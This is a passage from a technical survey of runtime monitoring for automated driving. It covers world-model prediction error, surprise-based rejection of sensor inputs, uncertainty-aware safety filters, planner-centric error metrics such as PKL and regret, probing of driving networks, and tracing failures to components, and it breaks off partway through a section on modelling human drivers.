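The arm experiment also shows why a single threshold is inadequate. The average error had already reached about 1.5 while the arm was fetching the ball, before any fault. A threshold low enough to detect the faulty elbow would therefore have raised a false alarm during the fetch. Scaling the error by what is normal for each phase of the task might solve this, but the study reports no false-alarm rates and does not compare the method with a baseline. Some changes also appeared only in individual measurements and not in the average.

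Domberg and Schildbach warn that prediction error does not measure danger directly. They suggest that a car might give less weight to errors along its path, which it can correct fairly easily, than to sideways errors.

### Comparing predicted and real camera images

Bogdoll and colleagues in Karlsruhe have worked on the same idea for driving. They point out that large collections of road data used to learn what is normal also contain unlabelled anomalies, and a world model that learns to predict these will no longer detect them as anomalies. They therefore recommend simulated data, where researchers can control what the model is trained on.

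In a bachelor's thesis from the same group, *Camera-based Anomaly Detection with Generative World Models*, Ollick (2024) tested the approach in CARLA. The world model, MUVO, predicts the next camera image from earlier images, lidar data and the car's actions. The detector compares this prediction with the actual image and gives each object in the scene an average anomaly score. The test data came from 16 scenarios with stationary anomalies, such as an animal standing on the road.

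The method of comparing the images strongly affected the AUROC. Average differences in pixel colour gave 0.65, and a measure of local structure gave 0.79. The best result, 0.83, came from comparing the features that a separate image-recognition network extracted from the two images. Comparing MUVO's older predictions with its newest one gave 0.49, no better than guessing. This is expected with stationary objects, because nothing happens that would make the model revise its forecast.

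These figures also slightly overstate the detector's performance, since it received the simulator's exact outline of every object. Even so, it gave high scores to ordinary cars and a cyclist that MUVO had failed to draw properly. An animal that stands still is easy to forecast, so the errors probably reflect MUVO's difficulty drawing unfamiliar objects. In that respect, the test measures reconstruction error more than prediction error, even though MUVO made a forecast.

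### Discarding surprising sensor data

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) use the novelty score to decide what the car should ignore. Their method, WISER, assumes that a very surprising input may come from a faulty sensor. The tracker that rejects measurements too far from their predicted position works on a similar assumption.

WISER first gives the world model one sensor input at a time and computes the surprise each causes. It then removes the most surprising input, then the two most surprising, and so on, recomputing the surprise each time. The driving policy acts on the combination with the lowest surprise. For seven inputs, this takes at most 14 evaluations, while trying every combination would take 127. In the CARLA tests, the short search did almost as well as the full one.

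A missing input would by itself increase an ordinary world model's prediction error. The researchers therefore removed random inputs during training so that the model learned to work with the remaining ones.

WISER was tested on three CARLA tasks: stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. Up to five inputs failed at once, through random noise, glare, unstable brightness or delayed images, and the policy received no information about which ones. WISER generally kept the highest driving scores as more inputs failed, while the unprotected system's scores often fell to near zero or below. It also outperformed a system that had trained with random missing inputs but could not choose which inputs to use. Delayed images were the hardest case and reduced every method's performance.

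At least one input always stayed clean, which made the task easier. Several inputs were also bird's-eye views that CARLA draws from its own record of the scene. A real car has to build these views from its cameras and lidar, so a camera fault could corrupt them too.

A system with a single camera has no other input to fall back on, so a second version of the method rejects the whole image and lets the policy act on the state that the world model predicted. Despite the paper's title, in the main tests this version rejects an image when its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average. On the four-lane road it scored higher than the unprotected model, a simple image filter and a world model designed to ignore noise.

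The researchers also tried surprise as the rejection score and compared it with a classifier trained to recognise random (Gaussian) noise. The table gives the driving scores when 75% of the images were corrupted.

| Corruption | Surprise | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 242 | 572 |
| Partly covered image | 276 | 484 |
| Colour fringes | 106 | −188 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 |
| Unstable brightness | 72 | −466 |

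The classifier was much better on the noise it had trained on, but it failed badly on three of the other corruptions. Surprise never failed that badly, which is desirable in a signal for unforeseen faults. However, its scores were modest, and the reported spread was larger than the score in every row.

### Is it a fault or a hazard?

Discarding a surprising input is right when the surprise comes from the sensor. If glare whitens one camera while the lidar and a second camera still agree with the forecast, the white image contains little information about the road. Acting on it could make the car brake or swerve for no reason.

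WISER's rule is wrong when something on the road causes the surprise. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van and at first only one camera has a clear view. The lidar and the other cameras still show the empty road that the model predicted, so the camera showing the child causes the most surprise. WISER's rule would favour a combination without that camera, because it selects the inputs that change the model's belief least, and the view of the child changes it more than the views of an empty road.

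Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues suggest that high surprise may indicate noise when it has no corresponding structure in the environment. Their selection rule tests only for surprise, not for such structure. They created the faults in their CARLA experiments deliberately, so the results can't show how often the rule would discard a real hazard in ordinary traffic.

The most likely cause of high surprise depends heavily on how often each cause occurs. Suppose a camera fault causes one second of high surprise every 100 hours, while other road users cause one such second every hour. Other road users would then cause 100 of every 101 highly surprising seconds, so a rule that always blamed the sensor would nearly always be wrong.

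A small additional experiment in the survival game Crafter comes closer to this problem. The researchers added a harmless-looking yellow blob that attacked the player, and cows that behaved like zombies. They gave the agent six views of the game, including a map of known dangers that did not show the blob. Keeping only the least surprising view tended to work better here than removing views one by one, and the researchers see some potential in this. However, they describe the benefit as a return to a predictable policy, and an agent can follow a predictable policy without recognising the new enemy.

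A safer design could leave a suspect image out of the position estimate but still report the surprise to the runtime monitor. If the surprising region is compact, moves smoothly, or appears at the same place in a second sensor, it is probably a real object. When the evidence is unclear, slowing down is usually better than continuing on the predicted state, because the car would otherwise be driving without a current image. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues also mention pulling over as a possible response after the method rejects an image.

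### Checking an action in advance

A prediction error can be measured only after the car has acted. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) check, before a robot acts, how well its world model can predict the consequences of the action. An ensemble of small networks predicts the next internal state for the proposed action. The uncertainty u is the part of the forecast's entropy that comes from disagreement between the networks.

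Conformal prediction sets the limit ε on this uncertainty, using recorded runs that the networks had not trained on. The filter then treats any action with u above ε as a failure, just like a known hazard such as a collision:

safety margin = min( margin to known hazards, κ(ε − u) )

where κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The software looks further ahead than the next step. It calculates the smallest margin the robot would meet if it behaved as safely as possible from then on. If that value is too low, a fallback policy replaces the proposed action.

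The first test used a simulated car that moved at 1 metre per second and could only steer. The researchers trained its world model on 1,000 runs that never entered a forbidden zone. The filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. But when the researchers raised the filter's limit by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

They also tried judging the predicted state alone, without the action that led to it, but this recognised only 56% of unsafe states. In one example, the world model predicted that a car entering an unfamiliar danger zone would jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked ordinary, so the mistake was visible only in the transition.

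In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, in 30% with a filter that accounted only for known hazards, and in 20% with the full version. The full version overrode 38% of the actions, and 8% of trials ended in neither success nor failure. Seo and colleagues also used the full version on a real arm playing Jenga, where the tower collapsed less often than with the simpler filter.

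In a car, such a filter could reject a manoeuvre before the car starts it if the world model can't reliably predict the outcome. But the filter's statistical guarantee only limits how often it wrongly rejects familiar actions, so it may still miss unfamiliar ones. The method also assumes that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation. Like any ensemble, it misses mistakes that all its networks share.

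### A planner that trusts the same wrong model

Some planners compare actions by using a world model to predict what would follow from each, so errors in the model carry over into the plan. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous path ends safely, the planner may choose that path, and a check that relies on the same forecast will approve it too.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that ordinary driving data cause this kind of mistake. Public datasets contain almost no crashes, and the risky moments they do contain nearly always end well because the drivers braked or steered in time. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns what happens after a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases in which no one was hurt.

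The researchers selected 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a collision involving the car with the camera. They gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, one image from shortly before the crash and the path the car then took. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista predicted a collision in 9 of the 100 cases and GEM in 12. The uncertainty of long forecasts can't explain this result, because the models only had to predict half a second ahead.

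The generated videos avoided the crashes in several ways. Most often, the car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at matching speeds so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Sometimes the other road user turned away or vanished.

The team then trained a new model on a roughly equal mixture of routine driving and real accident videos, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The new model predicted 86 of the 100 collisions. It also wrongly predicted a collision in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same accident collection, compared with 2% for the older models. No model wrongly predicted a collision in more than 1% of 100 routine driving clips from nuScenes. The new model is therefore more biased towards predicting collisions in accident-like footage, but much less so than its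 crash predictions alone might suggest.

Better forecasts also led to better choices between driving paths. In each of 200 difficult scenes, two driving policies proposed different paths, and only one succeeded. Using the new model to choose between them gave an average driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 using Vista and 0.959 if the successful path was always chosen.

The team also used recordings from a real van approaching a pedestrian dummy. Once the dummy started to cross, the new model favoured braking in all 30 test frames, while Vista did so in 30% of them. Before the crossing, the new model chose to brake unnecessarily in three of 30 frames, all just before the dummy moved. A human drove the van throughout, so the test measured the model's choices on recorded images, not the results of letting it drive.

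A prediction-error monitor, which the study didn't test, might detect the older models' overly optimistic predictions. Suppose a car approaches stationary traffic at 10 metres per second, and two seconds before impact the model predicts that the gap will stay at 20 metres. Half a second later the gap is 15 metres, so the error is 5 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 8.3 metres, so the car can still stop. If the model makes this mistake only in the last half second before impact, the error appears too late for the car to stop.

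With the corrected model, by contrast, the prediction error stays small when the car carries on and crashes as predicted. A monitor using such a model therefore needs a second alarm for predicted collisions.

### Gaps in the training data

A prediction error can reveal an optimistic forecast only if the system perceives the real outcome correctly. Hansen and Wang (2026) show in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that perception can also be too optimistic. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what happens, and trace it mainly to situations that are rare in the training data.

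A world model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated control tasks, showed three kinds of hallucination. In the first, the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, for example by redrawing a new maze with the walls of a maze from the training data. In the second, the model predicts nearly the same future whatever action it receives, which makes it useless for comparing plans. In the third, a longer forecast contains an impossible event, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a goal.

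The first kind is the most troublesome for a novelty score, which compares the prediction and the observation using the same codes. If the observation also receives the wrong code, the two may match while describing a scene that doesn't exist. Comparing the predicted image with the raw camera image would be safer, although Ollick's results suggest that it would also flag many ordinary objects.

Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals, none of which needs the real outcome:

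- The software turns a predicted state into an image and encodes that image again. A large difference between the two states suggests that the image lies outside what the model knows.
- The model produces each prediction in several steps. If the prediction keeps changing in the later steps, the memory and action probably give it little guidance.
- The software repeats the prediction with different random starting values and measures how much the results differ.

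Fast scenes raise all three signals even when the model is right, so the researchers divide each signal by the typical amount of movement. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, higher signals generally went with worse forecasts. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with forecast quality, where −1 would mean an exactly reversed order. The sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, so this figure doesn't show how well the signals would rank errors in an entirely new kind of scene.

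The experiments also tested two remedies for gaps in the data. Training equally on every task, instead of favouring those with the longest recordings, improved forecasts on the 200 familiar tasks. On ten new tasks it made no real difference, and the forecasts remained far worse than repeating the last image. Adding 50 recordings per new task and training further made the forecasts better than that baseline. When the software collected those recordings by choosing actions with a high warning signal, the average task score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, close to the 0.362 achieved with recordings from human players or expert policies.

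Hansen and Wang leave open whether these findings hold for larger models and real sensor data. If they do, giving more weight to rare moments in existing driving records won't supply the crashes those records lack. A company also can't send cars onto public roads to look for situations its world model predicts badly, so it would have to collect them in simulators and on test tracks, or use accident videos as the Wisconsin team did.

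## When a prediction error points to the planner

The size of a prediction error doesn't show whether the car should act differently. A monitor that reacted to every large error and ignored every small one would often interrupt sound plans and would miss some dangerous errors. Engineers also need to know why a plan failed, because a flawed planner needs new code or training, while an unfamiliar situation calls for caution on the road and more data afterwards.

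### A distant car and a merging car

Suppose an automated car is driving on a motorway at 90 km/h. The predictor forecasts that a car 150 metres ahead will change lanes, but it stays in its lane, so the forecast is wrong by a lane width of about 3.5 metres. The planner would keep the same lane and speed either way. The predictor also forecasts that a merging car will stay 1 metre clear of the automated car's side, but the merging car moves over early and ends up 1.2 metres from its forecast position, so the two cars touch.

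Ranked by size, the harmless error comes first. The chi-squared test doesn't fix this, because it takes no account of the consequences.

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often forecast errors cause failures. They took 100 uneventful runs of Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator and added random noise to the predicted paths. Noise of up to 0.1 metres caused failures in 1% of runs, 0.5 metres in 17% and 1 metre in 45%. Whether a one-metre error causes a failure may therefore depend on where it occurs.

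A direct way to find out which road users matter is to remove them. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) deletes one object at a time from a CARLA scene and measures how the PlanT 2.0 planner's driving changes. This shows each object's effect on the planner, but it takes a separate run for every object and is possible only in simulation.

### Planning KL divergence

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) looked for a way to score object detectors by how their mistakes affect driving. They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Given a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds, the planner assigns probabilities to the car's possible positions over the next four seconds, on a grid of 30-centimetre cells.

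They run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The planning KL divergence (PKL) adds up the differences between the two results:

PKL = sum over future moments of KL( positions given true objects ‖ positions given detected objects )

In a simplified example, the planner has two options, "continue" and "stop", at one future moment. With the true objects, it gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%. If the detector reports a car that doesn't exist directly ahead, the probabilities might change to 10% and 90%, and the PKL is 1.99. If the nonexistent car is 30 metres behind, they might change only to 94% and 6%, and the PKL is about 0.001. A standard detection score would penalise both mistakes about equally.

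On nuScenes, PKL penalised missed vehicles more when they were close or fast, while the dataset's own score hardly changed. Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of flawed detections that the two scores ranked differently and asked which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. Some comments suggested that participants hadn't fully understood the task.

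A car can't compute PKL while driving, because PKL requires knowing which objects were really there, and human annotators supply that afterwards. PKL also scores detections rather than forecasts, and it measures how much the plan changes, not how much more dangerous the plan becomes.

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) applied the idea to trajectory prediction but avoided KL divergence, which assumes some randomness in the planner or the data. If a planner always returns one path, even a tiny change of path makes the divergence infinite. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that all such scores depend on the planner, so engineers should compare only scores from the same planner. For example, a planner that ignores cyclists would give a missed cyclist a score of zero. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) discusses PKL in work on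 how critical each object is to the car's route.

### Comparing expected and actual cost

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that can run in the car. It uses the planner's cost function, which gives higher values to worse outcomes, such as being close to another vehicle. Each path that the predictor considers possible for another road user implies a cost, so the forecast gives a distribution of costs. The monitor then calculates the cost of what actually happens and raises an alarm if it is in the top p of that distribution, for example the highest 5%.

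Suppose the predictor forecasts that a car will stay in its lane, but the car turns. The forecast is equally wrong whichever way the car turns, but the monitor raises an alarm only if the car turns into the automated car's lane, because that raises the cost. Turning the other way lowers the cost.

In practice, the monitor draws M sample paths from the predictor and sorts their costs. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as the one ranked M − n. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

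sum from i = 0 to n of C(M, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from M. With p = 5%, 59 samples and n = 0, the actual cost must match or exceed every sampled cost, and the limit is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The limit on missed alarms is one minus this figure, which is a useless 95.2%. Setting n = 6 lowers the limit on missed alarms to 2.7% but raises the limit on false alarms to 97.3%. Farid and colleagues attribute this conflict to their mathematical analysis, since the detector achieved low rates of both in their experiments.

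Here, a "false alarm" is an alarm raised when the actual cost was outside the worst 5% of predicted costs, whether or not anyone was in danger.

The researchers tested the monitor on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded drives, with simulated road users that could react. They inspected 2,568 forecast periods by eye and marked 3.5% as containing a misprediction relevant to the car. The table shows each method's results at its best threshold.

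| Alarm signal | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, quantile test | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Cost, partial degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Cost, uniform degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Collision possible in the worst case | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Low probability of the observed position | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

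The last row is essentially a surprisal alarm, and it did far worse than the others. All three cost-based tests scored above 0.9, so most of the improvement seems to come from using the planner's cost and only a little from the quantile rule. The low-probability alarm sounded in 58.5% of 3,890 forecast periods from uneventful human driving, while the quantile test sounded in 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on the setting.

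The quantile test still produces too many false alarms. At its best threshold, it would raise about 208 false alarms for 83 correct ones on the nuPlan data. When the threshold was instead set from the formula to limit missed alarms to 5%, the test missed 13.9%. The formula was correct, but it applied to the worst 5% of predicted costs, while the human labels corresponded to roughly the worst 35%.

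Farid and colleagues also found that the monitor failed to detect prediction errors when the predictor had been very uncertain, because a wide forecast already includes some high-cost outcomes. The monitor also raises no alarm when the predictor correctly forecasts a dangerous manoeuvre. The test takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner has already calculated the costs.

### What the car should have done

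A high cost may be unavoidable. If a lorry sheds its load directly in front of the car, every available action may be bad. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, therefore ask how much better the car could have done if it had known how everyone else would move:

regret = reward of the best action in hindsight − reward of the action taken

Both rewards use the other road users' actual movements. If a distant car moves differently than predicted but the chosen action is still the best one, regret is zero.

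Raw rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the predictor expected a stopped truck to move off, and the automated car changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved aggressively at a junction. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, so the crash scored slightly lower. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert the rewards into probabilities, which give far more weight to better actions:

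P(action) = exp(reward of that action) / sum of exp(reward) over all candidate actions

Their generalised regret is the probability of the best action minus the probability of the action taken. It was 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

The conversion also makes the regret for a mistake smaller when there are more good alternatives. If the car can only brake, with a reward of 0, or continue, with a reward of −3, continuing has a generalised regret of 0.91. If it has four alternatives to continuing, each with a reward of 0, each gets a smaller share of the probability, and the regret falls to 0.23. The regret falls even though the car made the same mistake, and having more ways to avoid the mistake hardly makes it more excusable.

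The main experiment used 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, starting from recorded nuScenes traffic. The researchers selected the 20 worst scenes by each measure. The selections by average forecast error and by regret overlapped by only 35%. In one scene, the forecast error was large mainly because the predictor kept forecasting a lane change by a faraway vehicle. The selections by the two versions of regret overlapped by 95%, so the conversion to probabilities made little difference here.

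The detector from Farid and colleagues flagged every scene. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved too differently from the recorded drivers the predictor had trained on, which made its predicted costs unrealistic. A car in a new city could have the same problem. Regret doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use predicted costs, but it can be calculated only afterwards.

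High-regret scenes were also useful for training. The researchers retrained the predictor on some or all of the 76 available scenes and tested it on others. On the high-regret test scenes, training on the 20 scenes with the highest regret cut the collision cost by 65%, from 10.8 to 3.8. Training on 20 random scenes cut it to 7.2, and training on all 76 cut it to 1.2. The advantage over random selection is uncertain because the test included only three high-regret scenes and random selection reduced average regret just as much.

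Regret alone doesn't identify the faulty component. Nakamura and colleagues attribute high regret to mispredictions because they assume that the planner makes the best choice for the information it receives. If that assumption is wrong, a poor planner can have high regret even with perfect forecasts. The regret calculation also keeps other road users' movements fixed, although they might have reacted differently if the car had acted differently.

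### Finding forecasts inside a driving network

Some end-to-end networks output only driving actions, so they produce no explicit forecast to compare with the plan. Jeon, Kim and colleagues looked for implicit forecasts in three models in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). One learned to imitate recorded drivers (behaviour cloning). Another learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards for driving well in a simulator. The third, SMART, is an imitation-learning model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once.

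The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains more than 400,000 nine-second scenes. For the first two models, the researchers removed scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which the simulator couldn't handle, leaving about 90,000. They trained the behaviour-cloning model on 100 to 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement-learning model on 100 to 10,000. With the largest training sets, the collision rate with other vehicles on unseen scenes was 7.3% for the behaviour-cloning model and 2.3% for the reinforcement-learning model.

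The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to read the model's forecasts. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. One set of probes predicted which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and a second set did the same for the automated car.

The probes found much clearer evidence of a plan for the car itself than of a forecast for other vehicles. For the behaviour-cloning model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall equally, was above 50% for the car's own future position but below 10% for other vehicles. With more training data, the models got better at ignoring vehicles that would be far away, but they still didn't clearly favour nearby vehicles that were approaching over those that were moving away.

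Jeon and colleagues then compared the probe's output at 40, 30, 20 and 10 steps before each simulated collision with its average over whole episodes. In the behaviour-cloning model, the signal for the colliding vehicle was weak and scattered until the last 10 steps, when it became concentrated close to the car. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, based on far fewer collisions. The analysis did not include SMART.

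In ten steps, or one second, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. This is less than its braking distance of about 16 metres, so the signal comes too late to avoid a stationary obstacle. The analysis covers only collisions, though, so it leaves out any crashes a model may have avoided by detecting a dangerous vehicle earlier.

The models also relied on other vehicles in ways that made little sense. The car left the road more often when the researchers removed all other vehicles, even though this should have made driving easier. Most training scenes contain several vehicles, so the models may have learned to use them to tell where the road goes.

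To test whether the forecasts affect the plan, the researchers changed them inside the model. Each square has its own set of weights in the probe. Adding those weights to the internal values for another vehicle makes the probe place that vehicle in the chosen square:

new values = old values + strength × average weights for the chosen squares

The average is over the different forecast times. Jeon and colleagues then used the probes for the car's own position to check whether its plan had changed as it should. In "adaptiveness" cases, they moved another vehicle's forecast to create a conflict with the plan or give the car a reason to change speed. In "recovery" cases, they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one.

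| Model | Adaptiveness: plan changed | Recovery: plan improved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The interventions worked in 61% to 64% of cases, which is good evidence that information about other vehicles influences the plan. The behaviour-cloning model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it needed to, but sped up in only 4 of 15.

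The recovery cases are the closest test of whether a wrong forecast caused a bad plan, but there were only 34 of them. Five successes out of five could occur by chance even if the true success rate were 60%. The 14 failures may have come from the planning part of the network or from interventions that did not correct the forecast properly. In two SMART examples, the plan turned in the wrong direction after the researchers corrected the forecast.

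The researchers also used a probe to read every plan, with squares almost as long as three cars. No car drove the altered plans, so the results don't show that correcting a forecast would have prevented a crash. The plan may have responded to other information in the added weights, such as the vehicle's current position. These probes have F1 scores below 10%, which makes them too inaccurate to provide a useful prediction error while a car is driving.

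### Tracing a failure to a component

A wrong forecast can come from a software bug rather than a new situation. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The automated car had room to pass an almost stationary vehicle, but it stayed behind because the predictor wrongly expected that vehicle to block the way. The failure was visible in the car's plan, but the cause was a faulty filter that had removed the correct path from the predictor's options.

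*ROCAS* (2024), which analyses simulated accidents, gives another Apollo example. The predictor treated a car moving at 0.98 metres per second as stationary because its threshold for a moving obstacle was 0.99. The analysis traced the accident to that threshold. Slow cars are common, so collecting more data on rare situations would not fix this fault.

Zheng and colleagues use language-model agents to trace such failures. The agents propose which module may be responsible and check each idea against every module's recorded outputs. They try to distinguish the original fault from its later effects and from other modules' compensating actions. The agents identified the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs, but for only three when they had no description of the traffic scene. Most mistakes involved neighbouring modules, often because a fault in an earlier module first became visible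 in planning or control.

The test couldn't show whether the method recognises a difficult situation, because every case contained a known software fault and the latest version of Apollo passed the same scenario. *CorrectAD* (2025), by contrast, can't attribute a collision to the planner, because it asks a model to choose the cause from only objects in the foreground, the background or the weather.

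Many failures may have no single cause. When Wang and colleagues ran two existing test generators on Pylot, they couldn't attribute 237 of the 363 collisions to just one module, typically because several modules had made errors shortly before impact.

Novelty is also a poor guide to the cause. Advani found that the unfamiliarity of the camera image or of the bird's-eye view gave almost no indication of whether the planner VAD would make a bad plan. Neither an OOD alarm nor a familiar scene is therefore enough to tell whether the planner caused a failure.

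### A diagnostic procedure

Engineers can narrow down the cause by comparing three expectations with what happened. The first is the car's planned motion. Wang and colleagues measure how far the car departs from it by adding the difference between planned and actual position to the difference between planned and actual velocity. The second is the forecast of how other road users will move. The third is the result the planner expected, and the cost test from Farid and colleagues is suitable for this comparison.

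| Own motion | Others' motion | Plan's result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | As expected | As expected | No sign of a fault, but the plan may still be unsafe |
| As expected | Wrong | As expected | A misprediction that didn't affect the plan |
| As expected | As expected | Worse | The planner, or something missing from the forecasts |
| Wrong | As expected | Worse | Undecided: the road, the controls or an impossible plan |
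| As expected | Wrong | Worse | Undecided: the forecast or the planner |
| Wrong | Wrong | Worse | Undecided: possibly one cause behind both errors |

The first row includes plans that are dangerous by design, such as following a lorry at a distance of five metres.

The third row points most clearly to the planner. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes planners that drive safely but reach a required checkpoint late or not at all. A monitor that checked only for upcoming driving hazards detected none of these faults. Before blaming the planner, engineers should check whether perception missed an object, since the system can't predict the movement of an object it hasn't detected.

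Some planners can also be checked before the car moves. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors driving models that describe their intended manoeuvre in words, and tests whether the planned path matches the description. If a model describes slowing down but plans to accelerate, the path and description conflict regardless of what other road users do. The check can't detect a mistake that the path and description share.

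When only the prediction of the car's own motion is wrong, ice may have reduced the car's grip, the controller may have failed, or the planner may have planned a turn too tight for the speed. Engineers can test for a turn that was too tight by calculating whether the car could have followed the planned path on a dry road. Even if it could, the planner may still be at fault for not slowing down when there were signs of ice.

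When the forecast of other road users' motion is wrong and the result is worse than expected, engineers can rerun the planner with the movements that actually occurred, as in the regret calculation. If the new plan avoids the problem, the wrong forecast probably caused the failure. If the planner makes the same bad choice when a better action was available, the planner is probably at fault. This test doesn't show why the forecast was wrong. The situation may have been new, the predictor may have had a bug, or perception may have supplied a wrong position.

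When the car mispredicts both its own motion and that of other vehicles, the errors may have a common cause. If the car misjudges its own position, other vehicles can also appear to be in the wrong place. One error may also cause the other. For example, if the automated car brakes much harder than planned, the driver behind may swerve, and the swerve will look like a misprediction. The order in which the errors appear helps identify the source, although a fault doesn't always become visible first in the module where it began.

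Engineers can also replay the situation in a simulator with several planners. If only one fails, that planner is the likely cause. *AgentMoT* (2026), which has three ways of producing a driving action, failed at least once on 61 of its 139 training routes. On 32 of those 61, all three methods failed at least once. Those routes may be hard, or the three methods may share a weakness, so a failure by all of them does not identify the cause.

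## Surprise in recordings of real traffic

Engineers can't rerun a real traffic scene with a different planner, as they can in simulation, but recordings of real traffic contain behaviour that nobody scripted. Engineers can use them to check whether a surprise signal rises when something unexpected happens, and how often it rises when nothing unexpected happens.

### Two events recorded by Waymo vehicles

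Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tested their measures of surprise on Waymo vehicles' recordings of two events involving other cars. In the first, a car suddenly cuts in front of the car on its left. In the second, a car brakes abruptly and stops during a right turn, and the car behind has to respond. A trajectory predictor trained on real traffic made the forecasts, with a normal distribution around each future position. The researchers scored sideways and lengthways surprise separately, so a cut-in shows up in the sideways signal and hard braking in the lengthways one.

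The researchers expected surprise to peak about 5 seconds into the first recording and 5.5 seconds into the second. Antithesis peaked in both events and was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as intended. Surprisal stayed above zero even in uneventful moments, most obviously in the braking event.

The demonstration shows little more than that the calculation works on real sensor data. The researchers chose the events because a driver had done something surprising, so they knew where to look for a peak. Even if both events count as detections, a measure that detects only 22% of such events would detect both 5% of the time. The researchers also set no alarm threshold and included no long stretch of ordinary driving, so the study gives neither a warning time nor a false-alarm rate.

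Dinparastdjadid and colleagues recognise that a usable measure must also ignore irrelevant surprises, such as a pedestrian who suddenly runs across a park next to a motorway. They leave the choice of filter to later work. One option is to weight errors by their effect on the car's plan.

They also propose using surprise to reduce the false alarms of other measures. Time to collision is often short when a driver overtakes closely on purpose, so on its own it flags many harmless manoeuvres. Counting only moments that are surprising and have a short time to collision would exclude these planned manoeuvres. But the combined rule would also miss planned driving that is dangerous, such as steadily following a lorry too closely.

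### When a driver's response begins

In a laboratory, response time is measured from a stimulus, such as a light turning red, to the press of a pedal. Natural traffic rarely has such a clear starting point. Suppose a car drifts for two seconds before it crosses a lane line, and the driver beside it brakes half a second after the crossing. The response time is 0.5 seconds measured from the crossing and 2.5 seconds measured from the start of the drift. Drivers may also anticipate an event. Someone who sees a red light may brake before the car ahead does, and the response time measured from that car's braking would then be negative.

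Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe a solution that Waymo researchers proposed in 2022. It measures response time from the moment the evidence first contradicts what the driver expected. The driver responds once enough surprising evidence has built up. When the car ahead brakes for a red light, the driver expects it, so timing never starts. When a car drifts, timing starts once its movement no longer looks like ordinary wandering within a lane.

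Waymo's NIEON model uses this idea to estimate when an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the conflict would respond. The company has used the model in collision-avoidance tests of its automated vehicles. The starting point is still not entirely objective, because it depends on the forecast. A predictor that assigns a fairly high probability to sudden lane changes will give a later starting point than one that assigns them a low probability.

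### A model of a careful human driver

In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo model both what a driver does to avoid a collision and when. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act so that their observations match what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to make progress in the correct lane without hitting anything.

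The simulated driver repeats the same steps five times a second. It first estimates the other car's distance and speed from how large the car appears and how fast its image grows, a cue known as looming. It cannot detect growth slower than 0.00215 radians per second. If a car 1.72 metres wide brakes at 6 metres per second squared, this limit alone delays detection of the braking by about 0.2 seconds at a distance of 30 metres and 0.7 seconds at 60 metres.

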